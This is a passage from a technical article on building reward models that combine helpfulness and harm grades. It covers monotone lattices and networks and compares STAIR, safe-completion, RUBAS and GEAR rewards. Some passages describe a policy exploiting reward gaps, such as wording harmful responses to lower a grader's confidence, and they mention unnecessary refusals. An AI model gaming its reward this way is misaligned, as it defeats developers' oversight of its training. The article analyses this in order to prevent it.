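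Sartor and colleagues proved that the bounded activation is unnecessary. A network with non-negative weights can match any monotone function at any finite set of points if it has three hidden layers that alternate between ReLU and its reflection. A network with non-positive weights and ordinary ReLUs can do the same, provided the number of layers is even, because each pair of sign changes cancels and the ReLU between them acts as a reflected ReLU.

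Starting values are still a problem. If the first-layer weights are negative, the biases are zero and the inputs are positive, every ReLU in that layer outputs zero and training cannot begin. Harm counts are never negative, so a penalty network of this type would have exactly this problem unless the builder chose other biases. Sartor and colleagues avoid it with a layer that leaves the weights unconstrained:

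$$\hat f(x) = W^{+}\rho(x) + W^{-}\rho(-x) + b$$

Here $W^+$ contains the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The first term rises with $x$ because $\rho$ does. The second also rises, because a negative weight multiplies a function that falls. The sign of each weight, which can be learned in training, determines which way its part of the function bends.

On the COMPAS reoffending data, this design was 69.5% accurate, compared with 67.8% to 69.3% for other monotone methods. The choice of activation may matter more than this margin suggests. A plain network with non-negative weights scored 67.3% when Liu and colleagues gave it the same structure as their ReLU networks, and 69.3% when Sartor and colleagues used logistic-type activations, although other training details may also have differed.

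### Building the strong order into the inputs

Sign constraints on $m$ and $s$ do not by themselves make a severe element count for more than a mild one. For a linear penalty, an earlier change of features achieved this by using the total number of elements and the number of severe ones. The same change works for any monotone model. Write the penalty as

$$P(m,s) = g(m+s,\ s)$$

where $g$ never decreases in either input. Replacing a mild element with a severe one leaves the total unchanged and raises the second input, so the penalty cannot fall. That is strong pairwise monotonicity, and it needs no constraint beyond the ordinary ones on $g$. Nothing is lost either, because every penalty on whole-number counts that rises with $m$ and satisfies the strong condition can take this form.

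The construction also removes the conflict between the strong order and diminishing effects. Consider $P = \ln(1+m+s) + \ln(1+s)$.

| Elements | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One mild | 0.69 |
| Two mild | 1.10 |
| One severe | 1.39 |
| One of each | 1.79 |
| Two severe | 2.20 |
| Three severe | 2.77 |

Each additional severe element adds less to the penalty than the one before, as does each additional mild element, but two severe elements still get a larger penalty than one severe and one mild. This is consistent with Chen and Ye's proposition because the penalty is additive in the total and the severe count, but not in $m$ and $s$. With three levels of severity, the inputs would be the total, the number that are moderate or worse, and the number that are severe.

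### Lattices

A lattice is a look-up table that stores a value at each point of a grid and interpolates between them. Cotter, Pfeifer and colleagues (2015), at Google, trained monotone lattices by placing linear inequalities on the stored values. The smallest useful case has two inputs between 0 and 1, such as the probabilities $x$ of mild harm and $y$ of severe harm from two graders. It stores four values: $\theta_{00}$ for no harm, $\theta_{10}$ for mild harm only, $\theta_{01}$ for severe harm only and $\theta_{11}$ for both. The penalty is

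$$P(x,y) = (1-x)(1-y)\,\theta_{00} + x(1-y)\,\theta_{10} + (1-x)y\,\theta_{01} + xy\,\theta_{11}$$

Its slope in $x$ is $(1-y)(\theta_{10}-\theta_{00}) + y(\theta_{11}-\theta_{01})$, a weighted average of two differences between corners. The slope is nonnegative everywhere exactly when both differences are. The same holds for $y$, so monotonicity in both features is four inequalities:

$$\theta_{10}\ge\theta_{00}, \qquad \theta_{01}\ge\theta_{00}, \qquad \theta_{11}\ge\theta_{10}, \qquad \theta_{11}\ge\theta_{01}$$

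For the weak pairwise condition, swap the two inputs and subtract. Most terms cancel, leaving

$$P(x,y) - P(y,x) = (y-x)(\theta_{01}-\theta_{10})$$

so the weak condition only adds $\theta_{01} \ge \theta_{10}$.

The strong condition requires the slope in $y$ to be at least as large as the slope in $x$ at every point. The difference between the slopes is linear in $x$ and $y$, so its lowest value is at a corner. At $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ it equals $\theta_{01}-\theta_{10}$, as before. The other two corners give

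$$2\theta_{01} \ge \theta_{00}+\theta_{11} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_{00}+\theta_{11} \ge 2\theta_{10}$$

The penalty for severe harm alone must be at least the average of the penalties for no harm and for both harms, and the penalty for mild harm alone must be no more than that average.

| $\theta_{00}$ | $\theta_{10}$ | $\theta_{01}$ | $\theta_{11}$ | Monotone | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
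| 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes: $1.2 \ge 1.0 \ge 0.6$ |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | Yes | Yes | No: $1.2 < 1.3$ |

The second row fails when severe harm is already likely. At $x=0$ and $y=0.9$, adding 0.1 to the probability of severe harm gives a penalty of 0.600, but adding 0.1 to that of mild harm gives 0.606. If both graders answered only yes or no, the lattice would use only its four corners and the second row would be acceptable. The additional inequalities matter because the penalty includes an interaction between $x$ and $y$ and the inputs can lie between the corners.

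For counts from zero to three, the lattice has sixteen stored values, and Gupta and colleagues apply the same inequalities to each square of the grid. If graders report only whole-number counts, the lattice never interpolates and needs only the 21 inequalities from the section on fitting.

Lattice models usually pass each feature through its own curve before the look-up, which allows a coarser grid. The strong condition tightly restricts those curves, but if the inputs are the total and the severe count, each curve only has to increase.

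Gupta and colleagues trained their lattices with ordinary gradient steps. After each small batch, they moved the stored values towards ones that satisfy the inequalities, using ten steps of Dykstra's algorithm, which corrects for one constraint after another. Ten steps can leave small violations, so a longer correction at the end enforced the constraints to within numerical precision. Anyone who saves a model partway through training should run the same correction before using it. Training took 10–20% longer with the two-feature constraints than without them.

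The main limitation of lattices is their size. The number of stored values is the product of the grid sizes of all features (Zhao, Louidor and colleagues, 2022, *Global Optimization Networks*). With two grid points per feature, a lattice over the 21 yes-or-no statements that OpenAI used for safety rules would need $2^{21}$ values, about 2.1 million. The usual solution is to sum many small lattices that each use a few features. For a search-query problem with 19 features, Gupta and colleagues used 50 lattices with 6 to 10 features each. With two grid points per feature, these need at most 51,200 values in total, compared with 524,288 for a single lattice over all 19 features.

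Splitting the features this way also limits which of them can interact. If each lattice must satisfy the strong condition on its own, the output of any lattice that includes the mild-harm count but not the severe-harm count can't depend on mild harm. A builder should therefore put both counts in the same lattices.

### Additive networks

Chen and Ye used another structure, which gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs. In their 2022 paper on credit scoring, two units per network were enough. Because each network has only one input, they could check its slope at evenly spaced points, and training took about as much computation as for the same model without constraints.

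A model can also satisfy the weak order exactly by construction if its severe curve is the mild curve plus another increasing curve, $p_s = p_m + q$. Every severe step is then at least as large as the matching mild step, which is the weak condition. The increasing curves $p_m$ and $q$ can each be a one-input network with non-negative weights.

For the strong order, Chen and Ye put the related features into one network with several inputs and leave the rest separate:

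$$f(x) = \alpha + \sum_p f_p(x_p) + \sum_q f_q(\mathbf{x}_q)$$

where each $\mathbf{x}_q$ is a group of features. This model is easy to inspect. For the credit data, they could print the grouped network's value for all 27 combinations of zero, one or two late payments of each length. A reviewer could check every order by reading the table. The price is that features in different groups cannot interact.

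### Penalising slopes in the wrong direction

The grouped networks do not have sign constraints on their weights. Chen and Ye instead train them with a loss that grows when the order is wrong:

$$\min_\Theta\ \ell(\Theta) + \lambda_1 h_1(\Theta) + \lambda_2 h_2(\Theta) + \lambda_3 h_3(\Theta)$$

Here $\Theta$ contains all the network's parameters and $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, which for a reward model would be the Bradley–Terry loss. For a penalty with two kinds of harm, the other terms are

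$$h_1 = \iint \max\!\big(0,-\tfrac{\partial P}{\partial m}\big)^2 + \max\!\big(0,-\tfrac{\partial P}{\partial s}\big)^2 \, dm\,ds$$

$$h_3 = \iint \max\!\big(0,\ \tfrac{\partial P}{\partial m}-\tfrac{\partial P}{\partial s}\big)^2 dm\,ds$$

and $h_2$ is the same as $h_3$ except that it covers only the points where $m = s$. A slope in the right direction adds nothing, however steep it is. The term $h_1$ enforces monotonicity, $h_2$ the weak condition and $h_3$ the strong one. Since slopes at equal counts can miss a failure of the swap test when features interact, it would be safer to penalise failures of the test itself at many pairs of counts.

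Training starts with every $\lambda$ at zero. Chen and Ye then increase the weight of any term that is still positive, retrain, and repeat until every term is zero. Their printed algorithm stops when the smallest term reaches zero, but their description and the method's purpose require all the terms to reach zero.

If a negative slope fits the data better, a squared penalty can shrink the violation, but no finite weight removes it. Suppose that making the slope more negative improves the fit at a rate of 0.2. At a slope of $-v$, the penalty $\lambda v^2$ increases at a rate of $2\lambda v$, so the two rates balance at $v = 0.1/\lambda$. A weight $\lambda$ of 10 leaves a slope of −0.01, and a weight of 1,000 leaves −0.0001.

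Liu and colleagues observed this in practice and replaced $\max(0,\cdot)$ with $\max(b,\cdot)$ for a small positive $b$, as Chen and Ye did later. As printed, the change has the wrong effect, because the new term is constant for every slope above $-b$ and no longer pushes small negative slopes upwards. A term that does so is

$$\max\!\big(0,\ b - \text{slope}\big)^2$$

which is zero only when the slope is at least $b$. In the example, with $b = 0.01$, a weight of 10 is enough to bring the slope up to zero.

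The penalty works only where training evaluates it. Chen and Ye evaluate it on a regular grid, and Liu and colleagues evaluate it at 1,024 new random points from the whole range of inputs at every step. Both methods cover more than the training data, but the points become sparser as features are added. With ten harm features, the region where all ten are in the top fifth of their range is about one ten-millionth of the total, so a random batch would include a point from it about once in 9,500 steps. A policy trained to find high rewards could end up in a region like that.

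In return, the network can use combinations of weights that sign constraints forbid. Liu and colleagues multiplied the weights along each path from an ordered input to the output in four trained networks. Between 28% and 43% of the products were negative, even though the networks were monotone. Their networks scored 68.8% on COMPAS, one percentage point above min-max networks. After each round of training, they ran a formal check and multiplied the penalty weight by ten whenever the network failed it. Chen and Ye had no such check for the pairwise conditions. When the inputs are a few whole-number counts, a formal check is unnecessary because a program can compare all the combinations directly.

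| Model | What is certain | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | Order in each chosen feature, for all inputs | Choosing activations and starting values | With ReLU alone, curves bend only one way |
| Lattice | All required orders, after the final correction | Number of values multiplies with each feature | Features in separate lattices cannot interact |
| Additive network | Single-feature and weak orders, if built from increasing curves | Little more than an ordinary additive network | No interactions outside a group |
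| Slope penalty | Only what a separate check confirms | Repeated retraining | Small or rare violations remain |

A lattice is probably the simplest choice for a reward with one helpfulness rating and two harm counts, since every stored value is easy to interpret. A network with non-negative weights is better suited to a reward with dozens of graded statements. Slope penalties are most useful for conditions that are hard to build into a model, such as the weak order between features that interact.

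### Attaching the model to a language-model reward

In a reward model for language, any of these functions can serve as a combiner, a small model that turns grader outputs into one score. The builder runs the graders on both responses in every comparison and stores the results. The combiner computes a reward for each response from these stored results, and training adjusts its parameters to minimize the Bradley–Terry loss. Because the combiner has only a few inputs, the graders use most of the compute, and they also have to run on every new response to be scored.

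The fitted values in the first lattice in the table above imply that a harmless response beats an equally helpful one with mild harm 57% of the time, one with severe harm 65%, and one with both 73%. If the rates for severe harm look too low, the builder can add another linear inequality that requires a larger minimum difference.

The size of each penalty can depend on the prompt without weakening the guarantee. Let

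$$R = a(x)\,h - b(x)\,(m+s) - c(x)\,s$$

where a language model reads the prompt $x$ and outputs three unrestricted numbers, and the function $\ln(1+e^u)$ turns each of them into a positive weight. Both responses in a comparison have the same prompt and so the same weights. The language model can be as large and as flexible as the builder likes. In a network with sign constraints, the prompt's representation can simply enter through the free inputs. But the weights must come from the prompt alone. If the builder takes them from a hidden state that follows the response, adding a severe element to the response can change $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the order is no longer certain.

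The graders should normally stay fixed while the combiner trains, although training everything together can improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues predicted disease from chest X-rays, using a network that processed the image and two ordinary features that could only raise the prediction, age and the number of follow-up examinations. Accuracy was 62.3% when the image network was fixed and 66.3% when training adjusted it too. Adjusting it did not put the order at risk, because the patient's age did not depend on the image network. In a reward model, however, a grader produces the harm count. If annotators preferred some harmful responses, training could improve the fit by making the grader give those responses lower counts. The reward would still fall as the count rose, but the count would no longer measure harm.

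### Adding a text-based term

A few grades cannot capture everything that makes a response good, so developers may want to add the combiner to an ordinary reward computed from the full text. OpenAI's rule-based rewards have this form. The total is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{text}}(x,y) + R_{\text{comb}}(h,m,s)$$

The text term can outweigh the penalty for an added severe element. Training it together with the constrained term makes this likely wherever the data conflict with the constraint. In the example with biased comparisons, a text term could detect the harmful elements from the wording and restore the bonus that the constraint removed. The combined model may then fit the data as well as an unconstrained one and rank the responses in the same wrong order.

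Replacing the raw text score $r$ with $B\tanh(r/B)$ keeps the text term between $-B$ and $B$, which can restore part of the guarantee. The text terms of two responses then differ by less than $2B$. If each severe element lowers the combiner's score by at least $2B$, no wording can compensate for it when the other grades are equal. With $B = 0.5$, each severe element must lower the score by at least 1, while the text alone can still move a prediction from 50% to almost 73%.

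This protects the order only when the difference is at least as large as the limit. The text term can still outweigh a mild element's penalty of 0.3. If each additional severe element adds a smaller penalty, the guarantee ends at the first one that adds less than 1. A builder can state where the guarantee ends, for instance by promising the order only for the first three severe elements.

### The cost in accuracy

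On most data sets where researchers have compared them, models with and without the constraints were about equally accurate. The most thorough comparison is the study of prostate-cancer patients by Vallon and colleagues, although it used boosted trees rather than any of the models above. Five clinicians completed a survey about which features should always lower the chance of surviving ten years. The researchers then chose nine, including age, cancer stage and the level of a protein in the blood, and constrained the model accordingly. When trained on data from 68,345 patients, the models with and without constraints both had a ROC-AUC of 0.77.

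They also trained both kinds of model on smaller samples, from 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 random samples of each size. The constrained model was more accurate with 100 or 200 patients, and the two were equally accurate with 300 or more patients. The two models' predictions for individual patients still differed even with the largest samples. The unconstrained model broke the expected order even at values shared by many patients, so more data would not necessarily have fixed the problem.

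Gupta and colleagues measured the error of lattices that predict how often people install a phone app. More reviews and higher ratings could only raise the prediction, and a higher price could only lower it. Some models also had to satisfy range dominance, the looser of the two conditions that compare features.

| Squared error on test data | No constraints | Monotone | Monotone with range dominance |
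|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on other kinds of app | 1.279 | 1.276 | 1.250 |
| Tested on a random sample | 1.234 | 1.236 | 1.237 |

On the random sample, the differences are within the margin of error. When the models were trained only on family apps and tested on other kinds, the constraints reduced the error by about 2%. This second case is closer to a reward model's situation, because training a policy changes the responses the reward model has to score. However, the improvement is small and came mostly from range dominance, a constraint that does not rule out the faults described earlier.

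The credit and COMPAS results for the strong order also showed little loss. By contrast, the accuracy tables of Sartor and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues contain only monotone models, so they show which method for imposing an order is best but not how much accuracy is lost by imposing one.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to impose hard monotonicity constraints on language-model rewards and measure the effect on accuracy. The gain reported for ENCORE does not measure this effect, because both models compared had positive weights. A direct test would take fairly little work, because the same stored grades can train one combiner with the constraints and one without. It should report accuracy separately for pairs that differ in severe harm. It should also repeat the comparison with only a few hundred such pairs in the training data, because the prostate-cancer results suggest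 that constraints are most likely to help in that setting.

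## Combining helpfulness and safety when each changes the effect of the other

In the barking-dog example, response D could not score below C because both contained one severe element and D was more helpful. This order is wrong if D is more helpful only because it gives the exact dose of poison. A precise answer to a harmful request does more damage than a vague one. Helpfulness therefore improves safe responses but makes unsafe ones worse, and a reward that always rises with helpfulness cannot represent this.

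### What a global constraint does to the fit

Suppose annotators compare pairs of responses that differ by one point of helpfulness. They prefer the more helpful response in 720 of 900 pairs of safe responses, but in 20 of 100 pairs of unsafe responses. Three models fit these data as follows.

| Predicted preference for the more helpful response | Both safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 74% | 74% |
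| Interaction allowed, but reward never falls with helpfulness | 80% | 50% |
| Interaction allowed, no constraint on helpfulness | 80% | 20% |

The additive model has a single slope for helpfulness, $\ln(740/260) \approx 1.05$, which mostly reflects the safe pairs because there are more of them. It therefore rewards a policy for making harmful instructions more precise. The second model can fit a separate slope to the unsafe pairs. That slope would be negative without the constraint, which holds it at zero, so the model gives vague and precise instructions for poisoning a dog the same reward.

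Redefining the features can sometimes make the reward rise with helpfulness in every case. To do this, graders count each dangerous detail as a harmful element and rate helpfulness only on the legitimate parts of a response. If a single rating covers both legitimate and dangerous help, the reward needs an interaction between helpfulness and harm.

### STAIR's three requirements

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, derived such an interaction from stated requirements. STAIR is a method for training language models to reason about safety before they answer. Its reward depends on a helpfulness score $H$ and a safety score $S$, both between −1 and 1, with $S>0$ for safe answers and $S<0$ for unsafe ones. The reward $R(H,S)$ must have three properties:

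1. Every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one.
2. The reward rises with $H$ when $S>0$ and falls with $H$ when $S<0$.
3. At some fixed safety score $C_1$, differences in reward equal differences in $H$. At some fixed helpfulness score $C_2$, they equal differences in $S$.

The third property is there so that the method reduces to ordinary training on one score when the other doesn't vary. The theorem adds an assumption, that the slope in $H$ depends only on $S$, so that $\partial R/\partial H = F(S)$ for a continuous function $F$. For a twice-differentiable reward and $C_1 \ne 0$, the second and third properties then hold exactly when

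$$R(H,S) = F(S)\,H + S - C_2F(S) + c$$

where $c$ is a constant, $F(C_1)=1$, and $F(S)$ has the same sign as $S$, with $F(0)=0$.

The proof starts by integrating the slope over $H$, which gives $R = F(S)H + G(S)$ for some function $G$. With $S$ fixed at $C_1$, the third property requires $F(C_1)=1$. With $H$ fixed at $C_2$, the same property requires $C_2F(S)+G(S)=S+c$, which determines $G$. The second property determines the sign of $F$, so by continuity $F$ is zero at $S=0$.

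Taking $F(S)=S$, $C_1=1$, $C_2=-1$ and $c=0$ gives STAIR's reward,

$$R = SH + 2S = S(H+2)$$

The theorem allows other choices. With $F(S)=S$, any $C_2$ in $[-1, 0)$ gives a reward $S(H+k)$ that has all three properties, where $k = 1 - C_2$, so $1 < k \le 2$. A smaller $k$ gives helpfulness more influence relative to safety. The assumption about the slope also makes the reward linear in $H$, so the marginal effect of helpfulness can't diminish.

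### How the STAIR reward behaves

Since $H$ is at least −1, the factor $H+2$ lies between 1 and 3. It is always positive, so $R$ has the same sign as $S$, and every safe answer outranks every unsafe one. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial S} = H+2 \ge 1, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial H} = S$$

The reward therefore rises with safety everywhere, and the effect of helpfulness changes direction at $S=0$. Here are four points.

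| | $H=1$ | $H=-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $S=0.5$ | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| $S=-0.5$ | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The best answer is safe and helpful, and the worst is unsafe and helpful. Safety has lexical priority only in the division between safe and unsafe answers. Among safe answers, helpfulness can outweigh a difference in safety. For example, an answer with $S=0.5$ and $H=1$ scores 1.5, while one with $S=0.9$ and $H=-1$ scores 0.9. Safety can also outweigh helpfulness. On a harmless request, a useless refusal with $S=1$ scores 1, which beats a fully helpful answer whenever the grader gives that answer a safety score below one third.

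Near $S=0$ the rewards are close together, so a small grading error can reverse a ranking. If the grader gives a fully helpful answer $S=0.05$ instead of $S=-0.05$, its reward rises from −0.15 to 0.15, and it now beats a safe, unhelpful answer with $S=0.1$, which scores 0.1. Selecting the best of several candidates depends only on the ranking, so a small error that changes the ranking matters as much as a large one.

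If a continuous reward ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one, helpfulness cannot affect the reward at the boundary between them, where the safety score is zero. For any two levels of helpfulness, $H_1$ and $H_2$, a barely safe answer with $H_1$ must score higher than a barely unsafe one with $H_2$, and the same must hold with the levels exchanged. As both safety scores approach zero, these two conditions imply $R(H_1,0)=R(H_2,0)$. Close to the boundary, the gap in reward between safe and unsafe answers can therefore be arbitrarily small, and only a reward that jumps at the boundary can guarantee a minimum gap.

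Although the reward formula is smooth, Zhang and colleagues in effect introduced a jump in their experiments. The language model graded its own answers, rating helpfulness from 1 to 5 but safety only as safe or unsafe. If the two safety grades become $S=1$ and $S=-1$, rewards range from 1 to 3 for safe answers and from −3 to −1 for unsafe ones. Mistaking a harmful answer for a safe one then causes the largest error when the answer is most useful, raising its reward from −3 to 3.

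### What the STAIR experiments show

STAIR first trains the model on reasoning written by GPT-4o. In each of three later rounds, the model explores possible reasoning steps in a search tree, scores the final answers with the reward above, and trains on pairs of better and worse steps. The researchers tested the model on harmful requests from StrongReject, disguised with two jailbreak methods, and on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests with GPT-4's.

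| | StrongReject goodness (0 to 1) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.41 | 25.6% |
| After warm-up | 0.65 | 31.2% |
| After three rounds | 0.88 | 38.7% |
| Qwen2 7B, original | 0.38 | 20.1% |
| After warm-up | 0.74 | 20.3% |
| After three rounds | 0.85 | 26.3% |

The full method improved both safety and helpfulness, but about half of Llama's safety gain and three quarters of Qwen's came from the warm-up, before the reward was used.

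No ablation replaces $S(H+2)$ with another formula, so none isolates the effect of the reward. One compares training on single steps, which scores 0.70 on StrongReject, with training on whole answers from the same search trees, which scores 0.67. Others vary the number of rounds and the share of safety data.

The reversed effect of helpfulness may have mattered little, because the researchers kept a pair for training only if the better step's value exceeded a threshold. If that threshold was above zero, it excluded pairs in which both steps led only to unsafe answers, and those are the pairs whose order depends on the reversal.

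The guarantee that safe answers rank above unsafe ones also doesn't extend to steps, because standard tree search values a step by the average reward of the answers that follow it. If a step leads to fully helpful answers and a quarter of them are unsafe, its value is $0.75 \times 3 - 0.25 \times 3 = 1.5$. A step that always leads to a safe but useless answer has a value of only 1.

The most likely drawback of putting safety first is unnecessary refusals, which the experiments measured only partly. The researchers used only the unsafe requests from XsTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal. Qwen's score on a privacy test fell from 0.86 to 0.76 in the last round, and the researchers attributed a competing method's low score on that test partly to unnecessary refusals.

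### Weighted sums, products and vetoes

Other formulas are easier to compare at the same four points. Formulas that multiply scores need them to be between 0 and 1, so let $s=(S+1)/2$ and $h=(H+1)/2$. The veto in the last row assigns safe answers a score of $h$ and all others −1.

| Reward | Safe, helpful | Safe, unhelpful | Unsafe, unhelpful | Unsafe, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAIR, $S(H+2)$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
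| Sum, $S+H$ | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum, $3S+H$ | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Product, $s \times h$ | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Veto | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

**Weighted sums.** A sum with positive weights rises with both scores everywhere, so it always ranks the more helpful of two equally unsafe answers higher. A larger weight on safety puts safe answers first at these four points, but not near the boundary. The safety weight would have to exceed 100 to rank an unhelpful answer with $S=0.01$ above a fully helpful one with $S=-0.01$. Any weight above 1 is enough if the grader outputs only $S=1$ or $S=-1$.

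**Products.** OpenAI's safe-completions reward, which Yuan and colleagues describe as part of the training of GPT-5, has this form:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for full compliance with the content policy, 0 for severe or definite violations, and in between for borderline ones. The reward never falls as $s$ or the helpfulness score $h$ rises. When $s=0$, the reward doesn't depend on $h$, so a severe violation gets zero reward however helpful it is. When $h=0$, the reward doesn't depend on $s$. A borderline answer can still get a higher reward than a perfectly safe one, as when the first has $h=1$ and $s=0.6$ and the second has $h=0.5$.

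When $h=0$ the reward is zero, so a refusal with no helpfulness gets the same reward as instructions for a bomb. Yuan and colleagues make this tie less likely by also counting indirect help, such as an explained refusal or a safer alternative. Adding a small constant to $h$ would remove the tie. STAIR's reward is also a product, but its safety factor can be negative, and the 2 in its formula likewise keeps the helpfulness factor from reaching zero.

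To test the approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. One learned to either refuse or comply, and the other learned to give safe completions. Reviewers compared the models' responses to requests related to illicit behaviour, drawn from a set of 2,000 prompts. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other response more helpful in 30%. On malicious requests, automatic ratings put the helpfulness of the safe-completion model's safe responses more than one point higher on a four-point scale. The model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

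GPT-5 Thinking was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones, but the models differ in many other ways. Even the controlled comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying helpfulness by safety, because the examples in the earlier supervised stage also changed.

A product of yes-or-no indicators is much flatter. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares two rewards for training agents that use software tools. The simpler reward multiplies indicators that depend on the type of request. For a harmful request, the reward is 1 if the agent refuses and calls no tool, and 0 otherwise. The prompt, rather than the response, therefore determines whether calling a tool is good (for harmless requests) or bad (for harmful ones). The other reward, also called RUBAS, is a weighted sum of scores for three kinds of safety and for helpfulness.

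| | Average risk, product | Average risk, RUBAS | Tool use, product | Tool use, RUBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.2% | 15.9% | 80.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.4% | 24.8% | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 24.6% | 28.2% | 0.0% | 71.0% |

With the product, GLM-4.7-Flash stopped producing usable tool calls, so its low risk means little. Identical rewards may explain part of the difference. The training method compares eight attempts at the same request, and the model learns nothing from them if all eight get the same reward. An agent that succeeds in 5% of its attempts would fail all eight $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$ of the time. The RUBAS sum gives partial credit in such cases, but it also includes checks that the product leaves out, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula.

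A hard veto ranks safe answers above unsafe ones by a clear margin, but the reward drops sharply at the boundary between them. In the example, changing $S$ from 0.05 to −0.05 lowers the reward of a fully helpful answer by 2, compared with 0.3 under STAIR and 0.05 under the product. The veto also gives all unsafe answers the same reward, so a policy earns nothing extra for making a harmful answer less severe unless the change makes it safe.

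A safety veto has to apply to the total score, because inside a weighted sum it is only a large penalty. *OG-Rank* (Singh, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to rank medical orders for clinicians. During training, the model outputs a decision on whether an order is the right one, with an explanation, and a second language model scores the answer. The reward is a weighted sum of five scores between −3 and 3. A catastrophic safety failure sets the safety score to −3 but doesn't change the others. Safety has a weight of 2 out of 9.5, so an answer that fails on safety and is otherwise perfect gets 16.5. That is more than the 10.5 for a safe answer with the lowest decision score, which has a weight of 3, and perfect scores elsewhere. A catastrophically unsafe answer would probably lose points on clinical validity too, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

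### When one feature makes another count for more

A builder may know the direction of an interaction without knowing its size. For example, TensorFlow's tutorial on shape constraints simulates clicks on restaurants, where a high average rating matters more when it comes from many reviews. One more star raises the log-odds of a click by 1.33 for a restaurant with 200 reviews and by 0.27 for one with two reviews.

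The TensorFlow library can enforce two versions of this relation, both called trust constraints. For a reward model, let $x$ be the probability of harm that a grader reports and $t$ its confidence, measured for instance by how often repeated gradings agree. Edgeworth trust requires a given increase in $x$ to change the penalty at least as much when confidence is higher:

$$P(x+\delta,\,t+\varepsilon) - P(x,\,t+\varepsilon) \;\ge\; P(x+\delta,\,t) - P(x,\,t)$$

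for all positive $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$. Trapezoid trust requires the range of penalties at low confidence to lie inside the range at high confidence. When the penalty rises with $x$, this means that more confidence can't raise the penalty at the lowest $x$ or reduce it at the highest.

| Unsure, $x=0$ | Unsure, $x=1$ | Confident, $x=0$ | Confident, $x=1$ | Edgeworth | Trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
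| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |

Edgeworth trust isn't enough here because it allows the second row, where the penalty rises from 0.2 to 0.3 once the grader is confident that a response is harmless. The first row satisfies both constraints, but a policy could reduce its penalty from 1.0 to 0.6 by wording a harmful response so that the grader is less confident. The third row removes that incentive by keeping the full penalty whenever the grader reports harm.

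Both constraints require the output to be monotone in the main feature, here $x$, but allow the effect of the other feature to change direction. In the first row, higher confidence lowers the penalty for a harmless response and raises it for a harmful one, the same kind of reversal as in STAIR. $S(H+2)$ satisfies both trust constraints when safety is the main feature and helpfulness is the conditional one.

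A builder can therefore learn a reward of this kind from comparisons instead of fixing the formula. TensorFlow's *Flexible, controlled and interpretable ML with lattice based models* declares an Edgeworth constraint in one line of code that names the two inputs and the direction. Trust constraints alone don't put safe answers first, but a few linear inequalities on a lattice do. Use grid points at $S=-1, 0, 1$ and $H=-1, 1$, fix both values at $S=0$ to zero, and write $\theta_{S,H}$ for the rest. The requirement is

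$$\theta_{1,1} \ge \theta_{1,-1} > 0 > \theta_{-1,-1} \ge \theta_{-1,1}$$

Interpolation then ranks safe answers above unsafe ones, makes the reward rise with safety, and makes the effect of helpfulness change sign at $S=0$. The values 3, 1, −1 and −3 reproduce STAIR's reward exactly, but other values can be fitted to the data.

### Rubric criteria that depend on each other

A rubric can contain many such interactions. Credit for using evidence should count for little if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical caveat should apply only if the response gives medical advice. An ordinary weighted sum counts both whether or not these conditions hold. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) corrects this with a method called GEAR.

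For each prompt, GEAR uses a graph of the rubric in which an arrow runs from a parent criterion to each child criterion that depends on it. Grader scores $p_i$ between 0 and 1 serve as probabilities that the criteria hold. Starting with the criteria that have no parents, GEAR computes adjusted probabilities

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where $j$ runs over the parents of $i$. The retention factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the child's score that remains if the parent fails. By default it is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the child applies only if the parent holds. The reward is the weighted sum of the $q_i$, divided by the total of the positive weights.

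Suppose a grader gives 0.9 to "uses evidence" and 0.3 to its strong prerequisite, "facts are correct". The adjusted score is $0.9 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2) \approx 0.40$. A plain sum would keep the 0.9, and a hard gate with a cut-off at 0.5 would give 0.

Unlike the STAIR and safe-completions studies, the study by Lv and colleagues isolates the effect of the combining formula. They trained two language models with the same graders, rubrics and training budget and changed only how the scores were combined. These are the average results on benchmarks for medical conversation, writing and law.

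| | Weighted sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

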